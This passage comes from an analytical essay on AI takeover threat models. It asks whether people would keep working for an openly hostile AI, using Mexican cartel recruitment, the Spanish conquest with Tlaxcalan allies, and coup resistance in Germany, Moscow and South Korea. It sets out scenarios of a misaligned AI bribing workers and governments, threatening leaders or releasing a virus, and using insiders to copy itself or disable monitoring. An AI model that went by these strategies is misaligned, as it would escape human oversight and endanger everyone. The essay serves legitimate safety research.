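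The clearest hostile acts may also come too late to help, as with the robot armies in Shulman's scenario. But an AI might reveal itself while it still needed power crews and chip workers if it had to act early because its developer was about to replace it. Exposure would support the optimists' argument most in that case.

An AI might also reveal itself in order to make threats. Shulman discussed AIs that use the danger of biological weapons to deter an attack on them, and the AI headquarters Karnofsky described becomes safe partly because people are afraid to attack it. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the danger and whom it comes from. An AI relying on it would have to convince governments that it could do terrible harm, and would then have difficulty keeping everyone else unsure whether it was hostile.

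## Recruitment by openly violent criminal organizations

The optimist argument's fourth premise is that people would stop working for an AI, or others would stop them, once they knew it was hostile. Mexico's drug cartels are the strongest counterexample. They murder people in public, everyone knows it, and they still hire thousands of workers a year.

### The cartels as an employer

Cartels do not publish membership lists, so in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Science, 2023), Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope estimated the cartels' size from the members they lost. They used Mexico's yearly counts of homicides, missing persons and new prisoners from 2012 to 2021, and assumed that cartel members made up 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of the prisoners. They used newspapers and blogs to list 150 cartels active in 2020, with their alliances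 and feuds.

If a cartel has *c* members and all the cartels together have *C*, the model says that:

change in *c* = *ρc* − *ηc*/*C* − *θcR* − *ωc*²

The first term is recruitment, with every 1,000 members bringing in about 2.5 new ones a week. The second is arrests, which the model fixes at about 110 a week in total, so each member's risk of arrest falls as the cartels grow. The third is killings by other cartels. Here *R* is the combined size of those cartels, weighted by how widely they fight this cartel and reduced if this cartel has many allies. The last term covers dropouts and splits, which matter mainly in large cartels.

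In the model that best fitted the deaths and arrests, the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022 (range 160,000 to 185,000). In 2021 they recruited about 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to fights with each other and 5,700 to prison. Over ten years, about 17 percent of recruits die and 20 percent end up in prison, according to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Prieto-Curiel works.

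The paper says the cartels would have collapsed if they had recruited fewer than 350 to 370 people a week. Its own figures suggest they could have survived with fewer, because they lost about 235 members a week to deaths and arrests in 2021, and most of the recruits beyond that number made the cartels bigger.

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues also projected what would happen by 2027 under different policies, compared with 2022:

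| Policy | Cartel deaths | Cartel members |
|---|---|---|
| No change | up 40% | up 26% |
| Twice as many arrests | up 8% | up 6% |
| Half the recruitment rate | down 25% | down 11% |

Doubling arrests is therefore much better than doing nothing, but less effective than halving recruitment. The last row is more relevant to a misaligned AI, because even with recruitment halved, the cartels keep almost nine-tenths of their members after five years. If news of an AI's hostility only deterred new applicants, its workforce might shrink too slowly to matter. For the optimists to be right, people already working for the AI would have to leave too.

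### Doubts about the estimate

In a commentary in the same issue of Science, Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) praised the attempt but doubted that the model could show there were 175,000 members. The total depends on the assumed 10 and 5 percent, which have little evidence behind them. If both were twice as high, the cartels could be twice as large and the model would work just as well. It is also unclear whether someone who does an occasional job for a cartel counts as a member.

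Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, made a related objection. A cartel workforce of 100,000 that recruits 1 percent of its size and one of 50,000 that recruits 2 percent both gain 1,000 people, and data on deaths and arrests alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. Rojas also pointed out that the criticized paper's title does not follow from its results, since a government could reduce recruitment and arrest more people at the same time.

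Recent estimates conflict. Prieto-Curiel now puts total cartel membership at about 183,000, according to The Latin Times. But in July 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, the largest in the model, had 15,000 to 20,000 members, according to Unomásuno's *CJNG se reajusta y cuenta con 20 mil miembros*. The model's 2022 estimate for it was 31,000. If the model overstates every cartel's size by the same proportion, the total would be roughly 85,000 to 113,000.

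The forecast of rising deaths also looks doubtful, because official figures show homicides falling by about 40 percent under President Claudia Sheinbaum. In *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, Prieto-Curiel tells Zissis that he distrusts this fall because reports of extortion and missing people have gone up. CTC Sentinel (2026) likewise argues that violence in some states has probably fallen because criminal groups have adapted to pressure from the security forces, partly by making people disappear instead of killing them openly.

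The cartels remain a counterexample even after these corrections. At half the estimated size, they would still have close to 90,000 people. Soldiers killed the Jalisco cartel's leader, Nemesio Oseguera, known as "El Mencho", in February 2026, but in late November PBS News' *Mexico’s most powerful cartels adapt* (2026) still described organizations that adjusted to each new arrest.

### What the work pays

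Mexico News Daily's *No tape, no guards* reports that after Oseguera's death, the newspaper El Universal said it had obtained a payroll from one of the cabins where he had been hiding. Lookouts earned as little as $140 a week and gunmen about $225, when the minimum wage was about $90. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that a lookout's pay is about $7,200 a year, while a legal job and social programs together offer slightly less than $5,000. The cartel also provides food, transport, a uniform and a feeling of belonging.

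The extra money is small for the danger. Caulkins and colleagues calculated from the model that about 3.7 percent of cartel members die or disappear in the fighting each year. A recruit who joined only for the money would be accepting that risk for roughly $2,300 a year, although lookouts may face less danger than gunmen.

*An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (2000), by the economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, describes a gang that offered its recruits even worse terms. The paper uses four years of accounts from the gang, which sold crack in Chicago and had since broken up. Its foot soldiers, who sold drugs on the street, made about $2.50 an hour in the first year and about $7 in the last. Their risk of death was about 7 percent a year, or one in four over the four years. Many also held low-paid legal jobs, so they had another way to earn money.

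Levitt and Venkatesh concluded that the foot soldiers stayed mainly for the chance of promotion. The local leader earned more than ten times as much per hour as they did, though few of them could ever get his job. But the two researchers doubted that money alone, present or future, could explain why people joined.

Pay varies between gangs. In *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?*, Rodgers (2017) found that people involved in drug dealing in Managua, Nicaragua, earned much more than the typical local wage. He attributed the difference partly to a less centralized drug trade. These earnings could explain why the dealers worked, even if they had no hope of promotion.

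### Coca prices and false job offers

*Making a Narco* (Sviatschi 2022) studies parts of Peru where US antidrug policy made it more profitable to grow coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Parents there put more children to work on coca farms, and as adults those children were about 30 percent more likely to go to prison for violent and drug-related crimes. Sviatschi found no such effect in places where the coca went mainly to legal buyers, which suggests that children on farms supplying the illegal trade had learned skills and made contacts useful in it.

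According to Sviatschi's summary for the Cato Institute, dropout at the start of secondary school rose by 27 percent. The lasting effects were concentrated among children who were in their early teens when prices were high. Payments to families that kept their children in school reduced the harm. *Reducing Cartel Violence*, a 2025 study that Prieto-Curiel co-wrote, found that social programs can prevent some cartel recruitment, especially when they give vulnerable young people schooling and jobs.

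An AI would probably not have years to train people for crime from childhood, but it could hire people who had grown up doing criminal work. It could also raise local wages much faster than coca prices did. The Peruvian results suggest that it would recruit first in places where legal work pays badly and illegal work is already common.

Cartels recruit some workers by force. They post false job offers on social media, then kidnap the people who respond and make them join, according to The Latin Times. In early 2025, relatives searching for missing people found the Izaguirre ranch in Jalisco, which the Jalisco cartel had used as a training site. Mexico's security minister, Omar García Harfuch, said that recruiters had lured people there with false job advertisements, and that the cartel had tortured or killed some who refused the training or tried to escape.

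It is hard to say how common forced recruitment is. *Rescue in Mexico rekindles fears of CJNG forced recruitment* (Ferri, 2026) reports that in July 2026 soldiers freed four young men from a property near Guadalajara, where their captors had tied them up and beaten them, but the authorities did not say whether a cartel had been trying to recruit them. Many recruits volunteer. CSIS's *The Role of Social Media in Cartel Recruitment* cites a Meta employee who said that in nearly half of the recruitments the company found on Facebook, people had contacted cartel-linked pages to ask how to join. This is one employee's anecdote, but it fits the idea that much of the recruitment is voluntary.

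### Which motives would survive

People join violent organizations for pay, promotion, protection or belonging, or out of fear. Some of these motives would weaken more than others if the employer threatened everyone, including the recruit's own family.

Pay would still attract people, especially those who needed money this month and thought the catastrophe was distant or unlikely. It would attract fewer people as the danger came closer, since savings are worth little to someone who doesn't expect to live to spend them.

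The hope of promotion depends even more on the future. A foot soldier in Chicago could see that the leader was rich and had once been a foot soldier. An AI's recruits would have no such example, so the AI would have to persuade them that people would still have good positions after it took over. Some people might believe it anyway, or might expect to gain politically from helping.

Protection might be a stronger motive for helping a hostile AI than for joining a gang. A gang protects its members from rivals, while an AI could promise to spare its helpers and their children from a danger it had created. Recruits would have good reason to accept only if they thought the AI would keep its promise once it no longer needed them, but frightened people might accept a promise they doubted if nobody offered them a better one.

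Belonging is probably the motive for joining that an AI's known hostility would weaken most. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that cartel members recruit through friends, relatives and neighbors, so membership spreads within a neighborhood. He contrasted Acapulco, where this has happened, with Mérida, a city of similar size with almost no cartel members to start it. If an AI threatened the whole neighborhood, a recruit's friends and relatives would also be targets and would have strong reason to talk the recruit out of joining. An isolated person with an AI companion might not have friends who would do this.

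Fear works even on people who hate their employer, so revealing the AI's hostility would weaken it less than the other motives. But the Izaguirre ranch needed guards. Unless an AI had robots to do that job, it would have to find willing people to threaten the unwilling ones, or rely on threats it could make from a distance, such as blackmail. A threat also has to leave the victim a way to avoid the harm. If people believed that the AI would kill them whatever they did, they would have no reason to obey except to delay their deaths.

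### One worker's share of a catastrophe

Even a worker who expects a catastrophe may have little selfish reason to quit, because one person's work makes so little difference. Suppose an AI offers a technician $50,000 a year, and her help raises the chance that it kills everyone by one in ten million. She values her own life at $10 million, roughly what US agencies assume when they assess safety rules. Her expected loss from taking the job is $1. If she values her husband and two children as highly as herself, the loss is $4, and taking the job still leaves her $49,996 better off.

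If ten million people make the same calculation, and their contributions add up, they make the catastrophe certain. Each would have been far better off if all of them had refused. This is a free-rider problem, because everyone shares the benefit of a refusal but only the person who refuses loses the wage.

The result changes if she cares even slightly about strangers. With eight billion people at risk, a one in ten million chance amounts to 800 expected deaths. If she values a stranger's life at one hundred-thousandth of her own, those deaths are as bad to her as losing $80,000, and she should turn the job down. Most people care about strangers more than that. But few people think in expected deaths, so the risk may affect them less than needing to pay the rent.

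She may also reason that somebody else will take the job if she doesn't, in which case her refusal saves nobody. A driver is more likely to be replaced than one of the few engineers who can repair a particular machine. Suppose the AI needs only 1,000 people, and each raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000. The expected loss for the technician and her family is now $40,000, close to the wage. The AI could respond by offering a million dollars, which it could afford because it needs so few people.

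Governments can deter recruits more easily by threatening prison than by appealing to altruism. If a recruit would pay $3 million to avoid a prison sentence, a 2 percent chance of that sentence costs her $60,000, far more than her $4 share of the catastrophe. In Mexico, such threats are weak. Prieto-Curiel estimated that Mexico City had about 600 homicides in 2024 and that almost all the killers were still free.

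### How an AI would differ from a cartel

Rojas points out that the cartels employ only about 3 in every 1,000 Mexican workers. The model's estimate of 175,000 cartel members is about one in 740 of Mexico's 130 million people. If the rest of the world worked for a hostile AI at the same rate, it would have about 11 million workers. That is fewer than the tens of millions that Cotra thinks sustain today's AI systems, but thousands of times more than the AI would need at her milestone of 1,000 people with cameras and earpieces.

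However, most of those 11 million people would have the wrong skills. Cartels mainly need lookouts, gunmen and smugglers, whom they can train quickly. Caulkins and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had passed up a very profitable drug market for lack of ordinary workers. But around 2000, after some major producers shut down, a shortage of chemists limited the supply of LSD. Like those chemists, grid operators and chip engineers are scarce. They are also already well paid, so an extra $2,300 a year would not tempt them to risk their lives.

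Higher wages might help openly violent criminal organizations recruit. Caulkins and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent rise in US drug prices could bring in $1.5 billion, enough to pay every cartel member another $8,500 a year. A rich AI could also raise wages, as long as it could still deliver the money. Alternatively, it could guide unskilled workers through earpieces.

Cartels also depend on weak or corrupt officials. Oseguera's payroll listed alleged soldiers, federal prosecutors' staff and municipal police officers, according to La Silla Rota's *“El Mencho’s” Payroll*. An official who takes a cartel's money can expect his government to survive. If an AI were openly trying to overthrow every government, officials would have much more to lose by taking its bribes, and even corrupt police chiefs would have reason to arrest its workers. Institutions the AI had secretly captured could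 still protect it.

The biggest difference between cartels and a hostile AI is whom they threaten. Cartels kill rivals, witnesses, officials and many bystanders, but they need living people to buy their drugs and pay extortion. A gunman can reasonably hope that his job will make his family safer, or at least richer. Cartel recruits have shown that they will risk their lives and kill for modest pay, but they have not had to decide whether to do so for an employer that also meant to kill their families.

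## People and states that would help knowingly

Besides money, a hostile AI could offer a weak government the technology to catch up with its rivals, or promise survival to a frightened one. A few people would like AI to replace humanity and might help a hostile one without being bribed or threatened.

### Shulman's bargains

In his interview with Patel, Shulman described how an AI that had broken free of human control might bargain with governments. If the United States and its allies led in AI, the rogue AI could approach countries that lagged behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China. It would ask for server farms and for workers to build robots, all under its control, and offer advanced technology in return. A government would have trouble trusting promises about the distant future, so the AI could start with benefits the government could check immediately.

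Shulman's AI could also point out that if one government refuses, another may accept. Suppose 20 governments receive the offer and each is 95 percent likely to refuse. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is about 64 percent. If each is 99 percent likely to refuse, that chance is still about 18 percent. Real governments would watch each other, though, and could threaten to bomb or blockade any country that made a deal. A poor country with no chip factories and little spare electricity might also be of limited use to the AI.

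The AI could combine these offers with threats. Shulman imagined it releasing a slow-acting virus for which only it had the cure, so that people who surrendered would live and everyone else would die. It could also threaten leaders personally. An AI that had hacked enough phones and cameras would be able to locate a president and could hire people to kill him. A leader might give in to save his own life even if his country would do better to resist.

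Patel wondered "what government would be stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped even China or Russia would refuse, but admitted that the AI might get its servers by posing as a criminal gang. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, and that it had no objection to keeping humanity alive, which would require little of it. It would also negotiate better than any human politician and might know the other side's secrets. But Shulman did not think persuasion alone would be enough. When Patel suggested that an AI could destroy a country's morale with propaganda, Shulman answered that people resist persuasion a good deal and that propaganda would be one tool among many.

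Governments have bargained with powers they knew to be hostile. In October 1940, four months after Germany defeated France, the French leader Philippe Pétain announced that he would collaborate with Germany. He hoped for milder terms and the return of more than a million prisoners of war. In November 1942 Germany occupied the part of France it had left to him, and in 1944 it still held roughly a million French prisoners. But France had already lost when Pétain decided to collaborate. An AI that still depended on human work would be in a much weaker position than Germany was in 1940, and a government that disliked its offer could join the countries fighting it. Patel's objection is most convincing for governments with strong allies and least convincing for a regime that already expects its enemies to overthrow it.

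### The conquest of Mexico

Shulman's main precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used this conquest, along with Francisco Pizarro's in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean, to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take it over. He thought somewhat better technology and more experience of conquest had been enough for small forces to take over huge regions. An AI takeover might therefore look like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up ruling the winning side.

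Some readers objected that smallpox and other European diseases accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He later read several history books and said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

Local people did most of the fighting on the Spanish side in the conquest of Mexico. The city-state of Tlaxcala alone supplied tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the land, according to *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo. Estimates of the number of local fighters in the final siege of Tenochtitlan run as high as 200,000, compared with fewer than 1,000 Spaniards. Nobody has a reliable count of how many were Tlaxcalan.

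The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone. Aztec territory surrounded them, and a blockade kept them from nearby salt lakes, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. They also knew the Spaniards were dangerous, because they had fought them in September 1519 before allying with them. HistoryNet reports that four Spaniards were badly hurt in one battle, one of them fatally, and that the Spaniards claimed to have killed 17 Tlaxcalans.

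Tlaxcalans later testified that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighboring towns. They were asking the Spanish king for privileges when they testified, so they had a reason to remember generous terms. Carballo thinks they misjudged what a Spanish victory would mean. Spain intended to govern directly, whereas a victorious city in their part of the world taxed the people it had beaten but left them their own rulers and gods.

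Shulman told Patel that all of Cortés's allies were gradually subjugated. That is broadly right, but Tlaxcala did better than most. It kept partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its men helped Spain conquer other peoples from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. It still came under Spanish rule, and epidemics killed most of its population, as they did across Mexico.

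The story that a few brilliant Spaniards conquered the Aztec Empire comes mostly from the Spaniards themselves, so historians distrust it. "All of this is really just Spanish men aggrandizing their own story," Carballo says in Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Cortés also had help from Texcoco, one of the empire's three leading cities, where people had their own aims. The Tlaxcalans edited the story too. Pictures in a history they presented to King Philip II show local people giving Cortés turkeys where the two sides first met, but a map by the Otomi, their neighbors and allies, shows Spanish horsemen beheading people.

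If Carballo is right, Kokotajlo's essay overstates the role of Spanish cunning, since the Spaniards tipped the balance in a war already under way. This weakens the idea that a tiny force can conquer an empire, but it makes the bargaining Shulman describes look easier. An AI would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion if it could find a group that hated its neighbors more than it feared the AI.

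A misaligned AI might also need far fewer fighters than Cortés did. Shulman argued that the more an AI improves its allies' weapons, the fewer allies it needs. He cited the American invasions of Iraq, where he thought the casualty ratio had been about 100 to 1 in America's favor, largely because American weapons were better aimed. A country allied with the AI and armed this way could quickly become too dangerous to attack.

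The Tlaxcalans' choice was easier than the one an openly hostile AI would offer. They could not know how the Spanish Empire treated its allies, while a government today can read what happened to Tlaxcala. Spain also wanted living subjects who could work and pay taxes. Patel likewise said that much of the value of a conquered region is its people. An AI close to self-sufficiency would not need human subjects, so its helpers would have to rely on its goodwill.

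### Local control and the odds of survival

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas studied who helps each side in a civil war. For *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), he collected interviews and court records on villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation. He found that political sympathies explained less of this cooperation than one might expect. People tended to help whichever side controlled their village, because that side could protect or punish them. Many also informed on neighbors to settle private quarrels.

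Kalyvas divided territory into five zones, from full control by one side to full control by the other. Where one side has full control, hardly anyone dares to help its enemies. Where control is evenly split, people don't inform because those they betray could take revenge. Informing is most useful, and leads to the most targeted killing, where an army is dominant but still has enemies to find.

If people treated an AI as they treated these armies, their help would depend on who controlled the area. A town guarded by the AI's robots might provide workers and informers even if nearly everyone there hated the AI. In a town that the national government held firmly, people would report the AI's agents. This supports the optimists' view early in a conflict, when an AI might control no territory. It supports their view less if the AI can reach people through their phones, because it could then threaten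 someone even in a town full of government soldiers.

In a 2007 article, *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher argued that staying out of a war, which researchers had often assumed was the safe choice, can be as dangerous as joining. They reasoned that armies kill many people who belong to neither side, while fighters at least have weapons and comrades. Shulman's virus would be an extreme case, since refusing to help would be fatal.

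The comparison with a hostile AI is limited because villagers in the Argolid expected most people to survive the war whoever won. They also had to guess who would win, and Germany had more trouble finding willing helpers once it began to lose. An AI would have the same problem if people thought they could defeat it.

### Sympathy and attachment

Some people would favor the AI without being threatened. Sigal Samuel of Vox uses the term "AI successionists" for people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over, even if humans go extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label is too narrow, because many other technologists want to replace biological humans with transformed versions of themselves. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession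 instead of resisting it.

Holding successionist views does not amount to offering to help an AI kill people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists, such as the writer Daniel Faggella, explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction. It also describes Way of the Future, a religion founded in 2015 to worship a godhead based on AI. The groups most likely to help a murderous AI may be those that already want humanity gone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario involving people whose motives include revenge for past genocides, a wish to end suffering and a "fresh start" for AI, but it does not estimate how many such people exist.

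Polls suggest that most Americans do not want AI in charge, even a friendly one. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies would consider a success. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society.

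Young voters seem more open to AI rule. In a November 2025 poll of voters under 40 (Rasmussen Reports, 2025), 41 percent supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most policy decisions. Respondents were not told that the AI might be hostile, and some may mainly have been expressing a low opinion of lawmakers.

None of these polls asked whether people would help an AI that had attacked humanity. The answers would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who approve of an act may not be willing to take part in it. In another poll that Teslo mentions, 17 percent of voters supported the killing of a health insurance executive, but hardly any of them would have done it themselves.

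People who think AIs can suffer might still listen if Shulman's negotiator said that its makers had mistreated it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on surveys of 3,500 American adults, found more moral concern for sentient AI than the researchers or a group of forecasters had predicted. But 48 percent of respondents in one of these surveys also agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, so concern for AI can coexist with fear of it.

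Some people are also attached to a particular chatbot, like the users who demanded that OpenAI bring back GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Many of them might feel betrayed if a companion that had treated them kindly turned out to be planning mass murder. Others might refuse to believe the news.

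In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and the chatbot had praised his plan. The plan was his own, though, and the judge found that he had been psychotic. His case shows that a chatbot can encourage a disturbed person to commit a serious crime, but it is weak evidence about whether a healthy person would betray other people for a chatbot.

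### When a few helpers are enough

If one person in 1,000 would knowingly help a hostile AI, it would have about eight million helpers worldwide. That is too few to replace the tens of millions of people who Cotra thinks sustain today's AI systems, but far more than the few thousand she thinks could eventually be enough to sustain AI.

An AI would have more trouble finding willing helpers with scarce skills. If 5,000 engineers in the world can repair a certain machine and one in 1,000 people would help knowingly, the AI could expect only five of those engineers to help. If it needed 50, willingness would have to be ten times as common among them as in the general population. This is one reason to pay attention to successionist views inside AI companies, where a single employee could have access that outside sympathizers lack and use it to copy a model or switch off its monitoring.

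A helper who commands others can matter even more. Patel mentioned the British East India Company, which gained power in India by allying with some rulers against others. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the company's commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men against roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. But Clive had promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, who kept his large force out of the fighting. Clive won and Mir Jafar became ruler, but the company removed him three years later.

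Mir Jafar's soldiers only had to obey him to help the East India Company, whether or not they favored it. An AI that won over a head of state could likewise get work from millions of people who would have refused if it had asked them directly. Major Remer stopped helping the plotters of 1944 when Hitler, who outranked them all, telephoned and ordered him to. Workers whose head of state had sided with an AI could not count on such an order, and would have to decide for themselves whether to disobey.

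## Mass refusal to work under coups and occupations

Large numbers of people have disobeyed their rulers, often without orders from superiors. Non-cooperation is organized refusal to work, obey or provide supplies, without armed attack. It has helped to end several coups within days, which is the best evidence for the optimists' fourth premise. Other attempts have failed, and some of those led to hunger and mass unemployment.

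### Sharp's theory of power

*The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), by the American political scientist Gene Sharp, explains that non-cooperation can work because a ruler's power comes from other people. A president cannot personally collect the taxes, run the trains and guard the prisons. Sharp listed six things rulers draw on: authority, the number of people who obey, those people's skills, habits of obedience, material resources such as money and transport, and the ability to punish. Other people supply all of these and can withhold them. Even punishment depends on police and soldiers, who may also refuse.

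Sharp thought a nonviolent struggle could succeed in four ways. Occasionally the opponent comes to agree with the protesters (conversion). More often the opponent makes concessions without agreeing, because they seem the best way out (accommodation). In nonviolent coercion, the opponent wants to continue but no longer can. In disintegration, so many people leave the opponent's organization that there is no longer a body that could surrender.

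Sharp wrote that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people disobey and how much the rulers depend on them. People whose work the rulers don't need can still appeal to the people whose work they do need. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung called this the "great chain of nonviolence". For example, a town whose residents do no work for a hostile AI could plead with the engineers who maintain the AI's power supply.

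In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, thought Sharp's theory was useful to activists but too simple about why people obey. He pointed out that differences in pay, skill and ethnicity divide workers, that some owe the regime favors, and that a company can usually hire replacements. He also thought the theory worked best when there was an obvious oppressor. Staff at a captured institution would see only their usual managers, so they would not have one.

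### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920, the German government was trying to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units of former soldiers. One Freikorps brigade marched into Berlin, and on March 13 its backers declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, chancellor. The regular army refused to defend the elected government, which fled. A call for a general strike then went out under the names of the president and his Social Democratic ministers, though they had not officially approved it.

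More than 12 million workers went on strike against Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany, according to GHDI, an online archive of German history. By March 15, Berlin's traffic had stopped and its electricity, gas and water were off. Civil servants also refused Kapp's orders. Sharp and Jenkins write in *The Anti-Coup* that qualified people refused to serve as his ministers and that the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to give him money. On March 17 the Berlin security police demanded his resignation, and he fled to Sweden.

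The strike's contribution is hard to isolate because civil servants refused to cooperate at the same time. A few thousand officials may have hurt Kapp as much as millions of strikers did, since he could not use the ministries without them. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the resistance also spread to troops and police who had been neutral or had supported the coup. The strike may therefore have worked partly by persuading them that Kapp was going to lose.

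Sharp and Jenkins estimate that Kapp's forces killed several hundred people. The strike then set off a left-wing workers' uprising in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, where the fighting killed 1,600 people, according to History of War's *The Ruhr Uprising*. The government used troops to suppress strikes that continued after Kapp had gone, though the army had not protected it from him.

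### Soldiers who would not attack

Strikes contributed very little to the failure of the August 1991 coup in Moscow. Soviet officials who wanted to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him on August 18. They included the defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they seemed to control every armed force in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank and called for an unlimited general strike. Sharp and Jenkins write that the call "went largely unheeded", although some coal miners stopped work.

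Tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament building, blocked the streets with buses and talked to the tank crews. The crews of ten tanks turned their guns away from the building and promised to defend it. The plotters then planned an assault by paratroopers, interior ministry troops and the KGB's elite Alpha Group. The commanders of the paratroopers and the air force refused to take part. Hours before the planned attack, Alpha's commander also refused, saying he would not go against the people. The army began to leave Moscow the next day. Sharp and Jenkins count five deaths in the whole attempt.

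The crowd could not have stopped Alpha by force, but its presence meant that the soldiers could not take the building without killing many unarmed people, which they were unwilling to do.

A few skilled people also mattered more than millions of strikers during the Algiers revolt of 1961. French officers seized the city that April to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, but they could win only by replacing the government in Paris. Loyal pilots flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria, and others pretended their planes had broken down. Many soldiers stayed in their barracks. In France, ten million workers held a one-hour strike, which showed their support for de Gaulle but did not deprive the rebels of anything they needed. The revolt ended within five days.

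South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. About 1,500 soldiers took part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Confirm Deployment of 1,500 Soldiers During 12·3 Emergency Martial Law*. Some went to the National Assembly because the constitution let it vote to end martial law.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers slowed the troops down. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the army's helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. This delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at 11:40. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to drag the lawmakers out, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. At the military's counterintelligence command, all seven members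 of the legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that, according to an opposition lawmaker, soldiers from that command had also resisted their orders in various ways.

Citizens meanwhile blocked soldiers at the Assembly with their bare hands, and the troops hesitated, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. At 1:02 a.m., 82 minutes after the helicopters arrived, all 190 lawmakers who had got into the building voted to end martial law. No soldier fired at the crowd, and Yoon gave way a few hours after the vote.

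Strikes cannot explain this result, because the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called its general strike only after the vote, according to Morning Star's *South Korean union calls for general strike* (2024). Tens of thousands of metalworkers then stopped work for two hours at a time on December 5 and 6, according to IndustriALL's *South Korean metalworkers stage nationwide strike to defend democracy* (2024). The strikers demanded Yoon's resignation and may have added to the pressure on lawmakers, who impeached him on December 14.

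Colonel Kim is the most encouraging example for those who expect people to stop working for a hostile AI. He asked the helicopter units a routine question and said no when he got no proper answer, without having to organize anyone or prove that a coup was under way. Staff at a captured power company could do the same with an order that made no sense, although an AI would probably have prepared a better answer than the helicopter units did.

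The vote worked only because enough people respected it. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar vote (Won, 2025, *Testing Democratic Resilience*). Officers in 2024 also had reason to worry about being prosecuted later. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for their part in the attempt (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*). Yoon received a life sentence for rebellion and has appealed (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Fear of prosecution would restrain people less if they expected an AI to win and abolish the courts.

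A ruler can also replace soldiers who refuse. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against protesters. The Chinese government removed him, and other troops killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people there in June.

### The Ruhr in 1923

Coup leaders are weakest in their first few days, before they control much. An occupying army is harder to dislodge, and trying can be expensive, as it was in the Ruhr. French and Belgian troops marched into the region on January 11, 1923, after Germany fell behind on its First World War reparations. France hoped to take payment in coal and, less openly, to break up Germany.

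The resistance began in the unions and spread to officials and businesses. France expelled uncooperative officials with their families, sealed the region off from the rest of Germany and took over running the mines. In late March, French soldiers killed 13 workers, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Germans defend Ruhr Valley*. The blockade disrupted food supplies so badly that Germans evacuated 300,000 starving children to farms elsewhere, according to 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016).

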